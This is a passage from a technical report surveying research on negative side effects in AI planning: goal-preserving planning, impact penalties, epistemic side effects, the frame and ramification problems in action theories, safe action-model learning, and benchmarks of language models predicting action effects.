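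Planning to avoid side effects was always slower than standard planning, and in nearly every case it took at least ten times as long. Preparing the problem also took time. When Klassen and colleagues replaced every object in the storage problem except the hoists with three copies, preparation for goal-preserving planning rose from 0.9 to 48.5 seconds, although the extra objects were irrelevant to the task. They attribute this to their program making a separate copy of the actions for each combination of objects before it adds the bookkeeping, and they suggest ways to avoid this.

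### What the scores leave out

A goal-preserving plan protects only the goals in H. If H contains the beaver's tree but not a heron's nest, the truck might drive through the nest to keep the oil away from the tree. Klassen and colleagues warn in their ethical statement that an agent that protects some goals may disrupt the environment more than it otherwise would, and so block goals that nobody listed. They add that someone could use the same techniques to restrict other agents on purpose. For example, a planner could penalize plans for each goal they leave reachable instead of each goal they block.

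The score also covers only what another agent can do right after the plan ends, one goal at a time. Suppose the truck leaves enough clean water for only one of two animals. Each can still drink if it goes first, so the plan has no goal side effect, even though the second animal will find no water left. The score also doesn't cover a truck that blocks the raccoon's way while both are moving, because other agents act only after the plan has ended.

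All three scores, like the listed conditions, depend on what the model can express. If no fluent records whether the vase is intact, breaking it leaves the model's state unchanged and incurs no penalty. Klassen and colleagues suspect that this is why planning researchers had mostly overlooked the problem. People usually write a planning model by hand for one task, and often leave out fluents that describe its side effects. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, regard some such gaps as inevitable in any model of a complex setting. Models learned from data might include more detail. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, expect this to bring both a risk and a benefit, because users may specify less of what they want, but planners may be able to recognise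 side effects that the users never thought of.

### When something else changes the world

Minimal change is a worse objective when the planner is not the only source of change. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei and colleagues consider an agent penalized for any distance between the present state and the initial one. They call this a "very naive approach" because the agent would resist all change, including natural processes and other people's actions. If someone opened the curtains while a robot was making coffee, the robot would have a reason to close them again.

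Klassen and colleagues quote this objection and reply that classical planning normally assumes there are no other actors or outside events. Under that assumption, the planner causes every difference between the initial and final states. The reply therefore doesn't apply to a house where people live. As defined, Weld and Etzioni's restore condition has the same problem, since it also compares the final state with the initial one. But their procedure would leave the curtains open, because it adds clean-up goals only for the effects of the plan's own actions.

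Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards which actions to take, have tried measuring lost abilities instead of changed states. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes two such measures. Relative reachability penalises actions that make it harder for the agent to reach desirable states. Attainable utility preservation uses a set of auxiliary reward functions to represent other tasks the agent might have, and penalises actions that greatly change how well it could do them. The idea is that an action with large effects on many of these tasks probably also affects what people care about.

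Both measures concern the agent's own abilities, which can differ from those of others. In an example from Klassen and colleagues, a tall robot puts an object on a high shelf. The robot loses nothing, because it can still reach the object, but a shorter person can no longer use it. Goal side effects would count the person's loss if the person's goal is in H. In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022) brought this concern for others into reinforcement learning by adding other agents' expected future rewards to the agent's own reward. In their grid-world experiments, agents ranged from self-centred to selfless depending on the weight given to the other agents' rewards.

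*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* generalises attainable utility preservation. In the original method, a fixed number sets how heavily the penalty counts against the agent's reward. The 2026 method adjusts this number as the agent operates, which gives a formal guarantee on how often violations occur. It can also use any scoring function in place of estimates of future reward. A dont-disturb condition is stricter because it permits no violations, but it reliably prevents them only if the action model is correct.

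### Changing what people believe

Plans can also change what people know. Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023), in *Epistemic Side Effects*, define an epistemic side effect as a change in someone's knowledge or beliefs that isn't part of the agent's objective. The change may leave someone with a false belief, as when they still expect to find a cake that another person has eaten, or with less knowledge, as when a robot moves objects and nobody knows where they are. A true belief can also do harm. If a virtual assistant tells a man that the mall is open but doesn't mention a pandemic, he may go there and catch the disease.

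To avoid some of these effects, they extended the method from *Be Considerate* to people who see only part of what happens. When the robot finishes its task in state s, it receives

α₁r + γα₂E[V(h, s)]

where r is its ordinary reward for the last step, and V(h, s) is the total reward a person can expect from then on, given h, the things they have observed. The robot doesn't know what the person wants, so it takes the average E over several possibilities. The numbers α₁ and α₂ set how much the two parts count, and γ discounts later rewards. The history h matters because people act on what they have seen. If a robot moves the dishes while nobody is watching, a person will still look in the old cupboard.

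The method was tested in a small simulated kitchen, where a robot prepares a meal and a person comes in afterwards. The table shows how much reward the person lost because of the robot's actions.

| What happens in the kitchen | New method | Robot ignores the person | Robot assumes the person sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person needs dishes | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| The person needs utensils | 0 | 0 | 1 |
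| The person needs dishes but checks only one cupboard | 0 | never finishes | 0 |
| A sign warns of a wet floor | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| A closed cupboard contains expired food | 0 | 8 | 8 |

With the new method, the robot put the dishes and utensils back where the person expected them. It walked around the sign instead of knocking it over, and closed the cupboard so that the person didn't see the expired food and eat it. Assuming that the person sees everything did not help with the wet floor, because someone who could see the water would not need the sign. All five tests took place in one kitchen, and the researchers wrote the person's possible policies by hand. They say that finding out what people are likely to want and do is an important problem for future work.

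The formula rewards the robot for what people can achieve, so it doesn't directly penalize causing a false belief that leaves this unchanged. A symbolic planner can represent beliefs explicitly. In *Towards Human-Aware AI via Planning with Epistemic Preferences*, Klassen and colleagues add fluents for what each agent believes and turn preferences about these beliefs into action costs, much as with physical side effects. For instance, a user can ask that as many agents as possible have true beliefs. But the planner checks beliefs against its own model of the world, so it may try to spread a false belief if that model is wrong.

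The test problems involve agents who move about, tell each other secrets and sometimes lie. In one problem with four agents, the planner without preferences found a six-action plan in about 3 seconds. With preferences for agents to hold true beliefs, it took 33 seconds and found a 15-action plan that satisfied 14 of the 32 preferences. No plan could satisfy more than 16, because the list includes each statement and its negation. With the opposite preferences, for agents to hold false beliefs, the same planner found a ten-action plan that satisfied 10 of 32.

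## What happens when the laws are wrong or incomplete?

When a model omits an effect, such as damp ruining the gun's charge, the closed-world assumption implies that the effect will not happen. The same assumption that lets us infer that a painted object stays blue when it is moved to the garden can therefore also let us prove that a harmful plan is safe.

### A plan that is safe only in the model

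*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) describes a robot that has to push a box from one place to another as quickly as possible. Its designers overlooked the fact that pushing the box over a rug dirties the rug.

In the situation calculus, the mistake might look as follows. The modeller knows that spilling a drink dirties the rug and that washing cleans it, and the program derives the successor state axiom

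clean(do(a, s)) ↔ a = wash ∨ (clean(s) ∧ a ≠ spill)

The robot's goal is to get the box to its destination with the rug still clean. It can push the box across the rug in one action or around the rug in three. Regression reduces clean(do(pushAcross, S₀)) to clean(S₀), which is true. The program can therefore prove that the short plan keeps the rug clean, even though carrying out that plan in the real room leaves the rug dirty.

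With effect axioms alone, the program could not have proved that the rug stays clean on either route, so it would have rejected both the short plan and the detour. Closure lets it prove that both plans keep the rug clean, so the planner picks the shorter one. A stricter goal would not help, since the goal already requires a clean rug.

Safety checks that use the model also assume that its listed effects are complete. In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, a plan is safe if it reaches the goal and its danger count ends at or below a limit. An action raises the count only if someone has written the danger into the model. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) proves that with any planner, even one with false beliefs about the world, the robot starts an irreversible action only if physical measurements show that all the action's preconditions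 are true. But the proof assumes that an action changes nothing outside its listed effects, so an unlisted effect could still make the record of the world wrong.

A similar default can go wrong for preconditions. Many formalisms assume that an action is possible unless the axioms imply otherwise. *Metatheory of actions* (Herzig and Varzinczak, 2006) gives the example of a car that is certain to start if its battery is above 10 volts and certain not to start if it is below 8. At 9 volts, a program that uses this default concludes that the car will start, although the axioms don't imply that it will.

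### Laws that nobody wrote

A program can find some mistakes by comparing the laws with each other. A consistent theory can still entail a law that its author never wrote and would reject. Herzig and Varzinczak look for two kinds of implicit law: state constraints and conditions that make an action impossible.

They write [a]φ to mean that φ is true after every possible execution of action a, and ⟨a⟩⊤ to mean that someone can carry out a. Their main example, slightly simplified here, concerns the walking turkey:

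1. walking → alive
2. [tease] walking
3. ⟨tease⟩⊤

The modeller also lists which fluents each action can affect, and teasing is not listed as affecting whether the turkey is alive.

Suppose the turkey is dead. By the third law, someone can tease it. It then walks, so by the first law it is alive. But teasing cannot bring it to life, so it is also still dead. Because of this contradiction, the theory has models only in which the turkey is alive in every state.

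The error affects other actions. If the theory also includes the law that shooting a loaded gun kills the turkey, it implies that nobody can ever shoot a loaded gun, because the shot would lead to a state that doesn't exist. A program that checks whether any plan could kill the turkey would report that none can.

Herzig and Varzinczak's algorithm finds such constraints by checking each law that makes an action possible under some condition φ₁. It combines the action's other laws with the state constraints and looks for a condition φ₂ under which the action would lead to a contradiction. If it finds one, the theory entails ¬(φ₁ ∧ φ₂). The algorithm records this formula unless it already follows from the state constraints, then repeats the search until it finds nothing new. For teasing, φ₁ is always true and φ₂ is ¬alive, so the algorithm outputs "alive".

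Herzig and Varzinczak prove that the algorithm always stops, and that it returns nothing exactly when the theory has no implicit state constraints. Everything it returns follows from the theory, and adding the output to the written constraints leaves none implicit. The algorithm can require exponential computation, partly because it tries every combination of an action's laws.

The output does not show which law is wrong. The turkey theory has at least four possible repairs.

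| Repair | What the theory then implies |
|---|---|
| alive → ⟨tease⟩⊤ replaces law 3 | teasing is guaranteed to be possible only if the turkey is alive |
| alive → [tease] walking replaces law 2 | someone can tease a dead turkey, but this doesn't make it walk |
| teasing can affect "alive" | teasing can revive a dead turkey |
| "alive" becomes a written constraint | the turkey is immortal |

The third repair is absurd here, but Herzig and Varzinczak point out that it would be sensible if the fluent were "awake" instead of "alive". Sometimes the right response is to accept the output. For example, in a model of movement along a line of integers, the algorithm finds that nobody can be at two numbers at once, a law the modeller had forgotten to write.

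A second algorithm looks for implicit conditions that make an action impossible. It is guaranteed to find them only if the theory has no implicit state constraints, so the modeller has to run the first test beforehand. In one example, drinking coffee with sugar makes a person happy, and drinking coffee with salt makes them unhappy. The theory entails that nobody can drink coffee containing both, so a planner using it could never predict what happens to someone who does.

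Earlier tests by other researchers check whether every action is always possible. Herzig and Varzinczak object that these tests don't show which law to change, and that the turkey theory still fails them after someone has corrected it.

Neither of Herzig and Varzinczak's algorithms would find the mistake about the rug, because the laws for pushing, spilling and washing are compatible and entail no unwanted constraint. The laws omit a fact about rugs, which the modeller can learn only from the world.

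### Revising a law without disturbing the rest

When an observation shows that a law is wrong, the modeller would like to correct it and keep everything else. In his thesis, Varzinczak gives the example of a program that believes booking a flight always gives the passenger a confirmed seat. It then learns that if the flight is full, the passenger may go on a waiting list. The law [book] confirmed could give way to two weaker ones:

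¬full → [book] confirmed

full → [book] (confirmed ∨ waiting)

The program can still predict a confirmed seat when the flight is not full, and its laws about paying are unaffected.

*On Action Theory Change* gives a general method for withdrawing laws. Varzinczak represents a theory by graphs whose nodes are possible states and whose arrows show which states each action can lead to. The coffee-machine examples show what has to change in these graphs when a law is withdrawn.

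| Observation | Law to withdraw | Change to the graph |
|---|---|---|
| The coffee is cold | coffee is always hot | add a state with cold coffee |
| The machine has no cups, so the coffee runs away | buying always yields a hot drink | add an arrow to a state without a hot drink |
| A blackout stops a customer who has a token | anyone with a token can buy coffee | remove the arrows for buying from a state with a token |

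There are many ways to make such a change, and the method selects the graphs closest to the original. Varzinczak also gives algorithms that edit the written laws directly. He proves that their results match the changes to the graphs if the theory is modular, which roughly means it has no implicit laws.

Implicit laws make a theory harder to correct. For example, a modeller who wants to withdraw the claim that the turkey is always alive can't find it among the written laws, because it follows from several of them together. Herzig and Varzinczak prove that in a modular theory, which has no implicit state constraints, an action's effects depend only on the state constraints and that action's own laws, so correcting the law for booking can't change a prediction about paying. A modeller can make any theory modular, and needs to do so at most once, even if the theory changes later.

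### Learning only what the observations settle

A modeller can have a program learn the laws from records of earlier plans instead of writing them. Many learning methods can produce a model that allows an action where it is impossible or predicts the wrong effects. Safe Action Model (SAM) learning, which Juba, Le and Stern (2021) describe in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, avoids both mistakes.

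Let Pre(a) and Result(a, s) be the real preconditions and outcome of action a, and let Pre′ and Result′ be the learned versions. The learned model is safe if, for every state s and action a,

if Pre′(a) is true in s, then Pre(a) is true in s and Result′(a, s) = Result(a, s)

Any plan that works in a safe model therefore works in reality. To learn such a model, the program starts by assuming that every literal is a precondition of every action and that no action has effects. Since a fluent and its negation can't both be true, this forbids everything. For each observed transition from s to s′, the program then

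- removes every precondition that is false in s, and
- adds as an effect every literal that is true in s′ but false in s.

To see how this differs from closure, suppose the program first observes someone pushing a box over a dirty rug, and later over a clean one.

| Observation of pushing | Preconditions about the rug | Effects on the rug |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | clean and dirty | none |
| a dirty rug stays dirty | dirty | none |
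| a clean rug becomes dirty | none | dirty |

After the first observation, the learned model lacks an effect, as the handwritten one did. But it allows the robot to push the box only over a rug that is already dirty, so the missing effect makes no difference. The general proof uses the same idea. The program can miss an effect only if the literal was already true before every observed use of the action, and then the literal is still a precondition.

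This caution rules out plans that would work. If every observed push took place in daylight, and the model has a fluent for daylight, the robot will not push a box at night. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Juba and colleagues prove that no safe model consistent with the same observations allows more plans than the one learned by an earlier version of the method, which has no variables. They say the version with variables shares this property.

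They also bound how often the planner will fail to find a plan. Let K be the number of ways to fill the arguments of the model's fluents with the parameters of its actions. If the program learns from at least

(1/ε)(2K ln 3 + ln(1/δ))

recorded plans, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned model can't solve at most a fraction ε of future problems. In an example with a truck that delivers packages, K is 6, so 324 plans are enough for ε and δ of 5 percent. The number of objects doesn't matter, because what the program learns about driving from A to B also applies to driving from B to C. In practice the method needed far less data. On 12 standard planning domains, it learned the real model from at most two recorded plans. The bound assumes that future problems resemble the recorded ones, but the safety of the plans does not depend on this.

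Safety does depend on other assumptions. The program must have access to the whole state, and each action must have the same outcome in all circumstances. The
second assumption excludes the lamp circuit, where closing a switch lights the lamp only if the other switch is closed. The basic method also requires each of an action's parameters to stand for a different object. An extended version drops this requirement but may create exponentially many extra actions.

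Later work relaxes some of these limits. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (2024) covers effects like the lamp's. *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (2023) covers quantities such as fuel. Its first algorithm forbids an action with n relevant quantities until it has n + 1 independent observations of that action, while an improved version can use an action after a single observation. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) pairs the cautious model with an optimistic one, which allows every plan that might work. If no plan works even in the optimistic model, the problem has no solution. With enough demonstrations, both models converge on the true one.

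Much of the newest work handles harder observations or richer models, but with weaker guarantees or different aims. *SkillWrapper* (2025) describes a robot learner that invents its own predicates. Its model is sound and complete if what it has learned is correct. *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (2026) has the learner explore where it is uncertain, whereas SAM learning uses only existing records. *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) tests learning from partly hidden observations and reports that its method performs well. One of its two scores counts how many of an action's defining predicates the method recovers but ignores some predicates it wrongly adds, so a high score does not guarantee that a plan will work.

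In SAM learning, "safe" means only that plans work as predicted. Even after the program learns that pushing the box across the rug dirties it, a planner whose goal doesn't mention the rug may still push the box across it. And if no fluent records whether the rug is clean, a model can be safe in this sense without predicting the dirt.

### Side effects found after deployment

Saisubramanian and colleagues define negative side effects as effects that are both undesired and missing from the model, which is narrower than this report's "side effect". In their earlier survey, they collect cases that designers discovered only once a system was in use. A robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and smeared them round the house. In South Korea, another caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor. Self-driving cars in Boston stopped for seagulls that wouldn't move, until developers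 added the knowledge that a car can edge forward to startle the birds.

Designers can miss side effects because they are hard to foresee, because people use systems in places unlike those where the designers tested them, and because users differ in what they mind. A vacuum cleaner's problem with hair, for instance, emerged only after the product reached Asia. Sensors alone do not solve this, because a robot may detect that it has scratched a wall but have no information that people object to scratches.

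Their 2022 paper proposes two remedies. In the first, the robot learns a penalty for side effects from people's feedback or its own exploration, then plans again. Its task still comes first, but the user sets a "slack", which is how much worse the robot may perform the task to avoid side effects. A user might accept a slightly slower route round the rug but prefer a dirty rug to a route that takes ten times as long. In the second, a person changes the surroundings, for example by moving the rug. This works even if the robot's model can't represent dirt, and it can remove side effects that the robot has no way to avoid. Both remedies are for harms that people can tolerate for a while, since the robot may cause some before anyone corrects it.

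### Larger vocabularies and less complete goals

When one person writes both the model and the goal, the two usually fit together, because that person has had to think about each fluent and can mention the ones that matter in the goal. Klassen and colleagues argue in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* that learning the model from data weakens this connection between model and goal.

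A user who didn't build the model may not have thought about what the robot could break on its way. They may not know that the model has a fluent for broken vases, or may misunderstand a learned fluent, for example by misjudging how small an object must be to count as "small". If learned models bring planning to more people, more users will be untrained, and some will expect the program to avoid injuring anyone without being told to. Generating goals from ordinary language may encourage the same expectation.

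Klassen and colleagues distinguish these incomplete goals from faults in the model itself. If the model's vocabulary has no word for a harm, the user can't directly ask the planner to avoid it. If the model wrongly implies that the harm is impossible, as with the rug, even a complete goal doesn't protect against it. A learned model with a large vocabulary can help with missing words, but only if the learning program records more than the effects that matter for one task.

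Their position paper reports no experiments, and the planning problems in their earlier work used handwritten models that already contained the relevant fluents. They recommend test problems designed to expose side effects, and programs that watch for side effects while a plan runs. They also discuss a method by Nguyen and colleagues in which the planner offers several different plans and the user chooses one. A user who knows that boxes make rugs dirty could choose the detour even though the model treats both routes as clean, but would have to spend time comparing the plans.

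## Can language models predict what an action changes?

A large language model is a program trained to predict how text continues. Given a description of an action in ordinary English, it can predict the action's effects without a formal model or write a formal model for a solver to use. Researchers have tested both uses, mostly in the small artificial domains of planning research, where a program can compute the correct answers.

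### Tests with models from 2026

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Each model answered the 1,040 questions of *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025), which cover eight tasks, including predicting an action's effects. The models answered first directly, then with written step-by-step reasoning, and then inside a program that let them keep notes in files as they searched.

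The results fit a statistical model with two separate abilities, in which the chance of a correct answer is

p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are a language model's two abilities, and b₁ and b₂ measure how much of each the question requires. Because the factors multiply, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. If the factors are 0.9 and 0.3, the chance of a correct answer is 27 percent.

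Huang and colleagues distinguish two abilities. Operational reasoning matters most for predicting effects and for deciding which actions are possible in a given state. It improved with larger models and when models wrote out their reasoning. Structural enumeration matters for questions about everything that could happen later, such as which facts can never become true. It hardly improved, even when the models could keep notes.

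*Computation, Not Memory* (October 2026) examines whether an agent acts on a change that has already happened. It uses pairs of histories, one ending with a file locked and the other with it unlocked. Without written reasoning, the agent moved the locked file in 17 pairs and the unlocked file in 4. When it wrote out its reasoning first, it moved the locked file in 4 pairs and the unlocked file in 37. The experimenters then swapped the reasoning between the two histories, and the agent moved the locked file in 39 pairs. Written reasoning therefore helped the agent use the current state, but the agent also followed reasoning that contradicted the history.

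Neither study measures indirect effects separately. Nobody seems to have published a test that does so with models from 2026, so it is unclear how well current models predict these effects. The results below come from older models.

### Listing everything that changes

One question in *ACPBench Hard* describes some cities, trucks, airplanes and packages, then asks the model to list which facts become true and which become false when someone loads package p3 into truck t1. The correct answer is that p3 is now in the truck and no longer at its old location. The model gets credit only if both lists are complete and contain nothing else.

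This was the easiest of the eight tasks for most models. OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model that reasons at length before answering, got 89 percent right. OpenAI's GPT-4o, also from 2024, got 78 percent, and four smaller models got between 36 and 43 percent.

Even o1-preview made mistakes. It left out that a block is clear after someone stacks it on another block, and that taking a picture leaves a rover's camera uncalibrated. It also added false effects, such as that sending rock data to the lander empties the rover's store. This is the same kind of error as predicting that the object turns green on its way to the garden.

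Some of these errors may come from missing information rather than poor reasoning. The question about the truck describes the domain in general terms but doesn't list the effects of loading. A reader can guess those from common sense, but few would guess that a camera loses its calibration. When Kokel and colleagues added the PDDL description, which lists every effect, DeepSeek V3's accuracy on this task rose from 76 to 88 percent. They point out that someone who has the PDDL files could run an ordinary planner instead.

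The models did much worse at listing all the actions that are possible in a state. o1-preview again had the best score, at 44 percent. A planner that relied on such a list could miss a plan if the list omitted a possible action, or return a plan that doesn't work if the list included an impossible one.

All these domains are in STRIPS form, so even the clear block counts as a direct effect.

### Effects that depend on other effects

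Handa, Dolin and colleagues (2024), in *ActionReasoningBench*, tested indirect effects in eight planning domains. They computed the correct answers with answer set programs and used sequences of 1, 10 or 19 actions in the test. For some questions they rewrote the domain descriptions and added fluents that depend on other fluents, up to four levels deep. In the blocks world, the chain is

clear(x) ↔ nothing is on x and nobody is holding x

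stable(x) ↔ clear(x) ∧ ontable(x)

paintable(x) ↔ stable(x) ∧ handempty

display(x) ↔ paintable(x) ∧ nothing is on x

Putting a block on the table can therefore make the block clear, stable, paintable and on display, although the action's description mentions only its new position. The results table gives the share of correct answers to questions with such constraints.

| Actions in the sequence | GPT-4o, free answer | o1-preview, free answer | GPT-4o, true or false | o1-preview, true or false |
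|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 25% | 81% | 86% |
| 10 | 0% | 23% | 57% | 79% |
| 19 | 0% | 8% | 57% | 71% |

Over all lengths, o1-preview answered 18.4 percent of the free-answer questions correctly. The 57 percent score on true-or-false questions is weak evidence of any ability, because guessing would get about half of them right. The last two scores for o1-preview leave out one of the three question types, for which it returned no response because the prompts were too long.

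The samples are very small. We can calculate the number of questions from the standard errors that Handa and colleagues report. If a share p of n answers is correct, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), so a result of 71.43 percent with a standard error of 17.10 points gives n = 7. By the same calculation, each result for a single question type and sequence length is based on three to seven questions, and the 18.4 percent is 7 correct answers out of 38. A 95 percent confidence interval for that figure runs from about 9 to 33 percent, so the apparent decline with longer sequences could easily be chance.

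GPT-4o's score of zero is still striking, because without the added constraints it correctly answered 82.5 percent of free-answer questions about an action's effects in one-action sequences. The two scores aren't exactly comparable, since people graded the answers about indirect effects and another language model graded the rest. Handa and colleagues found that GPT-4o often left out the added fluents even though the description defined them. They suspect that its training data included these well-known domains and that it reproduced the usual effects, but they did not test this explanation.

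In one published answer, a single mistake leads to several others. GPT-4o correctly states that block b1 is on b4 but also lists b4 as clear. It then infers that b4 is stable, paintable and on display, and it makes the same four errors about another covered block.

In the second, someone takes block b9 off b8. According to the description, b9 should now be in the hand. The answer from o1-preview puts b9 on the table and leaves the hand empty, and as a result it wrongly describes several blocks as paintable. The first error is in a direct effect. Scoring only whole answers doesn't show whether a model reasons badly about indirect effects or starts with the wrong direct effect.

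The chain in the blocks world also tests only part of the ramification problem. Each added fluent has a definition, much like a derived predicate in PDDL, so the model has to apply the definitions in order. The questions don't test whether the model can work out which fluent should change when a constraint alone doesn't determine this, as in the lamp circuit.

### One action at a time

Wu and Liu (2025), in *ProRAC*, try to improve predictions by splitting the task into steps. Their program first has a language model extract the starting state, the actions and the question from the text. It then calls the model separately for each action, providing the action, the current state, a description of the domain and some worked examples, and the model returns the full new state. Before each update, the model also checks whether the action is possible. In a final call, the model compares the last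 state with the question.

They tested this approach on three sets of questions, including ActionReasoningBench, with GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. The table compares this approach with giving the model the whole problem. It shows some of the largest gains and losses, not typical results.

| Domain and task | Model | Whole problem at once | One action at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
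| Mystery (deliveries with limited fuel), effects of actions | GPT-4o | 45.5% | 91.3% |
| Mystery, effects of actions | DeepSeek-V3 | 52.2% | 100% |
| Depots (trucks and hoists), full state | GPT-4o | 73.7% | 94.7% |
| Visitall (a robot on a grid), full state | GPT-4o | 80% | 53.3% |
| Grippers (a robot that carries balls), effects of actions | GPT-4o-mini | 84.6% | 59.6% |
| Goldminer, checking a plan | DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 40% |

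Wu and Liu attribute the gains to the shorter input at each step. They think the method did worse in Visitall because the starting state lists every connection between locations, which makes the input long even for one step. GPT-4o-mini often did worse too, which they attribute to its smaller size. An error in one call also carries over to all later ones.

Part of the improvement may come from the worked examples. When DeepSeek-V3 received the whole Mystery problem with two examples, its accuracy on effects was already 91.3 percent. Judging from the percentages in that row, there were probably only about 23 questions.

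While checking their results, Wu and Liu found wrong labels in ActionReasoningBench. They corrected those they could identify but did not have time to check every question. In one case, the second of 19 actions has a hoist put down a crate it isn't holding, yet the benchmark labels the whole sequence as possible. The 19 actions are in alphabetical order, so a program may have sorted a valid plan after computing the answer.

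They sort the remaining errors of the language models under the three classic problems:

- **Frame problem:** the model changes the state of an object that the action doesn't affect, or fails to update one that it does.
- **Ramification problem:** someone moves a block from the top of another to the table, and the model doesn't recognise that the lower block is now clear.
- **Qualification problem:** the model overlooks that an action's preconditions are met, or adds preconditions of its own.

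These labels are looser than the original terms. The standard PDDL description of the blocks world lists the lower block becoming clear as an effect of unstacking, so no general law is needed to derive it. In the qualification errors, the model fails to apply a complete list of preconditions. Most of the errors are failures to follow a description that already contains the answer. Similarly, Wu and Liu's description of Depots states that lifting a crate leaves the surface beneath it clear. ProRAC's success there shows that a model can apply written effects step by step, but it doesn't show whether the model could derive unwritten ones.

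### Letting the model write the laws

*LLM+AL* (Ishay and Lee, 2025) uses a language model only to translate natural language into causal laws in BC+, a recent relative of the action languages ℬ and 𝒞+. A solver then reasons over these laws. If the translation is correct, inertia and indirect effects follow from the semantics of BC+, and the solver tracks every fluent through the whole plan.

The translation has several stages. The language model first chooses names for the fluents and actions. It then writes down relevant knowledge in English, including facts that the problem leaves unstated, such as that crossing a river changes the boat's location. Next it turns each sentence into a law:

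cross(V) **causes** loc(V) = Loc **if** going(V) = Loc

Finally, the solver runs the program, and the language model revises it in response to error messages and the results of tests that the model wrote itself. For instance, one test might put too many people in the boat, and the model would mark that test as one that should have no solution.

Ishay and Lee used 30 problems, all variations on well-known puzzles. Some are McCarthy's variations on the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, in which a group has to cross a river without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank.

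| | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that run | 7 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Programs that give the correct answer | 5 of 30 | 15 of 30 |

Revision fixed most of the syntax errors, but 11 of the final programs ran without giving a correct answer, so their laws or queries must have misdescribed the problem. In the river puzzles that the system failed to solve, a person had to make 3.1 corrections on average, compared with 2.2 in the other puzzles. Ishay and Lee consider this a small number of corrections, and found that language models working alone generally failed to reach correct answers even after people pointed out their mistakes. Correcting the programs still requires someone who can read BC+ and notice what is wrong.

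The system solved seven river puzzles without human help, as many as o1-preview solved on its own. These experiments date from 2024, so they don't show whether a newer model would still benefit from a solver. The advantage of the written laws is that a person can inspect and repair them.

The solver can detect syntax errors and contradictory laws in a program, but not a missing law. If the language model doesn't predict that pushing a box across a rug dirties the rug, it will probably write neither the law nor a test for it, and the program will have the same gap as the handwritten model.
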